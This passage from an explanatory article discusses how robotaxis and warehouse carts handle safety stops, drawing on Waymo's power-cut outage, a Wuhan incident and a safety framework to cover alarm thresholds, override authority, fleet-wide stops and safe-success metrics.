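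By this account, the cars stopped to wait for confirmation rather than because a monitor had detected a fault. A policy required them to request confirmation in some situations, presumably from remote staff, and they had to wait in a queue for it. Waymo doesn't say how many cars waited or for how long. The insiders in The Paper's report had cited San Francisco as a similar case of cars stopping under a minimal risk strategy, but Waymo's explanation doesn't support that comparison.

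Requests for remote help can back up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 evenly spaced requests a minute, no car has to wait long. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next car to join the queue will wait five minutes. Halving the number of requests would prevent the backlog.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request fewer confirmation checks. The company introduced the confirmation rules as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and it is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It is also sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The drawback is that with fewer checks, there may be nobody to correct a car that misjudges an intersection.

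As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park. Unlike the earlier stops, these were deliberate, and the cars could choose where to park. Waymo then returned them to their depots in waves.

### A response and a deadline for each alarm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that developers specify five things for every condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the cart, the result might look like this:

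| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner is running | A kick every 100 ms | 300 ms without a kick | Brake at once and stop within 1.3 s of the last kick | The cart may restart itself once, then a technician |
| The path ahead is free | An ultrasonic reading every 100 ms | An echo from within 1.2 m at full speed | Brake at once and stop within 1 s | A worker who goes and looks |
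| The control room can reach the cart | A heartbeat every second | 5 s without one | Slow to 1 m/s and park in a marked bay within 60 s | The control room, once the link is back |

A missing heartbeat from the control room is no evidence that the cart's brakes, sensors or planner have failed, so the cart can still park itself. Under the framework, a machine that loses its connection should lose only the abilities that depend on it, and must still be able to brake and reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

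China plans a similar rule for automated cars. According to 凤凰网, the final draft of a mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, would require a car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟修法 设自驾车道路交通安全制度* gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start date.

To avoid a collision, the car must detect the fault and come to a standstill within the fault-tolerant time interval. A car that stops in traffic also needs a deadline for its removal. Having staff arrive within five minutes may be realistic for one car but not for 100. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes per car, the last of 100 cars would stand in the road for more than three hours.

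### Who may override a stop

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that collision protection work independently of the task planner, and that the planner not be able to override it. Otherwise, the cart's planner could cancel the ultrasonic alarm because its map shows a clear corridor.

People are too slow to prevent most collisions, but with the right information they can often judge whether a stopped machine may continue. If the cart sends its laser map to an operator in the control room, the doorway will look clear and the operator may release the brakes. The operator needs a camera picture or the ultrasonic reading, because the map contains the error that triggered the alarm.

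Under the framework, a machine should resume only after a person or system has resolved the condition and renewed the machine's permission to move. The machine should also record who took control, when, and on what information. A timeout that automatically ends a stop is also an override, even though nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. Sometimes a machine has no better option, as when Schiaparelli needed its disputed radar data to land.

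An emergency button helps only if it reaches someone who can act. Lu told reporters that his calls for help didn't get through at first, and he eventually phoned the police.

### Keeping a fleet from stopping all at once

Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and each stops unexpectedly once in 500 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour, and a small recovery team can handle them. A hundred independent stops in one evening would be practically impossible, so that many almost certainly have a common cause. The cars may depend on the same servers, run the same faulty software, or all be affected by the same unusual event, such as a power cut.

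A company can limit each of these problems. If the cars can pull over without the servers, a server failure leaves them at the roadside instead of in the fast lane. Installing new software on a few cars first limits how many can fail together. The company needs enough remote staff for the worst hour it is prepared for, or the cars need a safe way to proceed without an answer.

Cars that lose a connection could also react at slightly different times, so that they don't all look for parking or contact the control room at once. Staggering reactions this way suits only hazards that develop slowly. A car about to hit somebody should brake immediately.

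### Setting a threshold when stopping is dangerous

If stopping were free, a machine could stop at the slightest doubt. Let S be the harm from an unnecessary stop, M the harm from missing a real hazard, and p the probability that the hazard is real. If stopping fully prevents M, the machine should stop when the expected harm from continuing is greater than that from stopping, pM > (1 − p)S, or

p > S / (S + M).

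With M = 1,000 and S = 1, as in a quiet warehouse, the machine should stop if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If S is 100, as it might be in the middle lane of a fast road, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A 2 per cent chance would therefore justify an immediate stop in the warehouse but not on the road, where the car might slow down, take another measurement or move towards the shoulder. Real values for S and M are hard to obtain, but using the same alarm threshold in every location means assuming that stopping is equally harmful in all of them.

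*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes measuring outcomes mainly by the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the machine completes its task without an unacceptable violation, so a cart that never moves scores zero. The framework also separates unsafe failures from safe ones, in which the machine gives up but remains safe and recoverable. It divides safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions.

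Whether a stopped robotaxi counts as a safe or unsafe failure depends on where it stopped. If a company recorded only that each car had stopped, the Wuhan outage could be mistaken for 100 safe failures. Under the framework's definition, the cars that stopped in fast-moving traffic with passengers inside would count as unsafe failures, even if a self-check had stopped them as designed.
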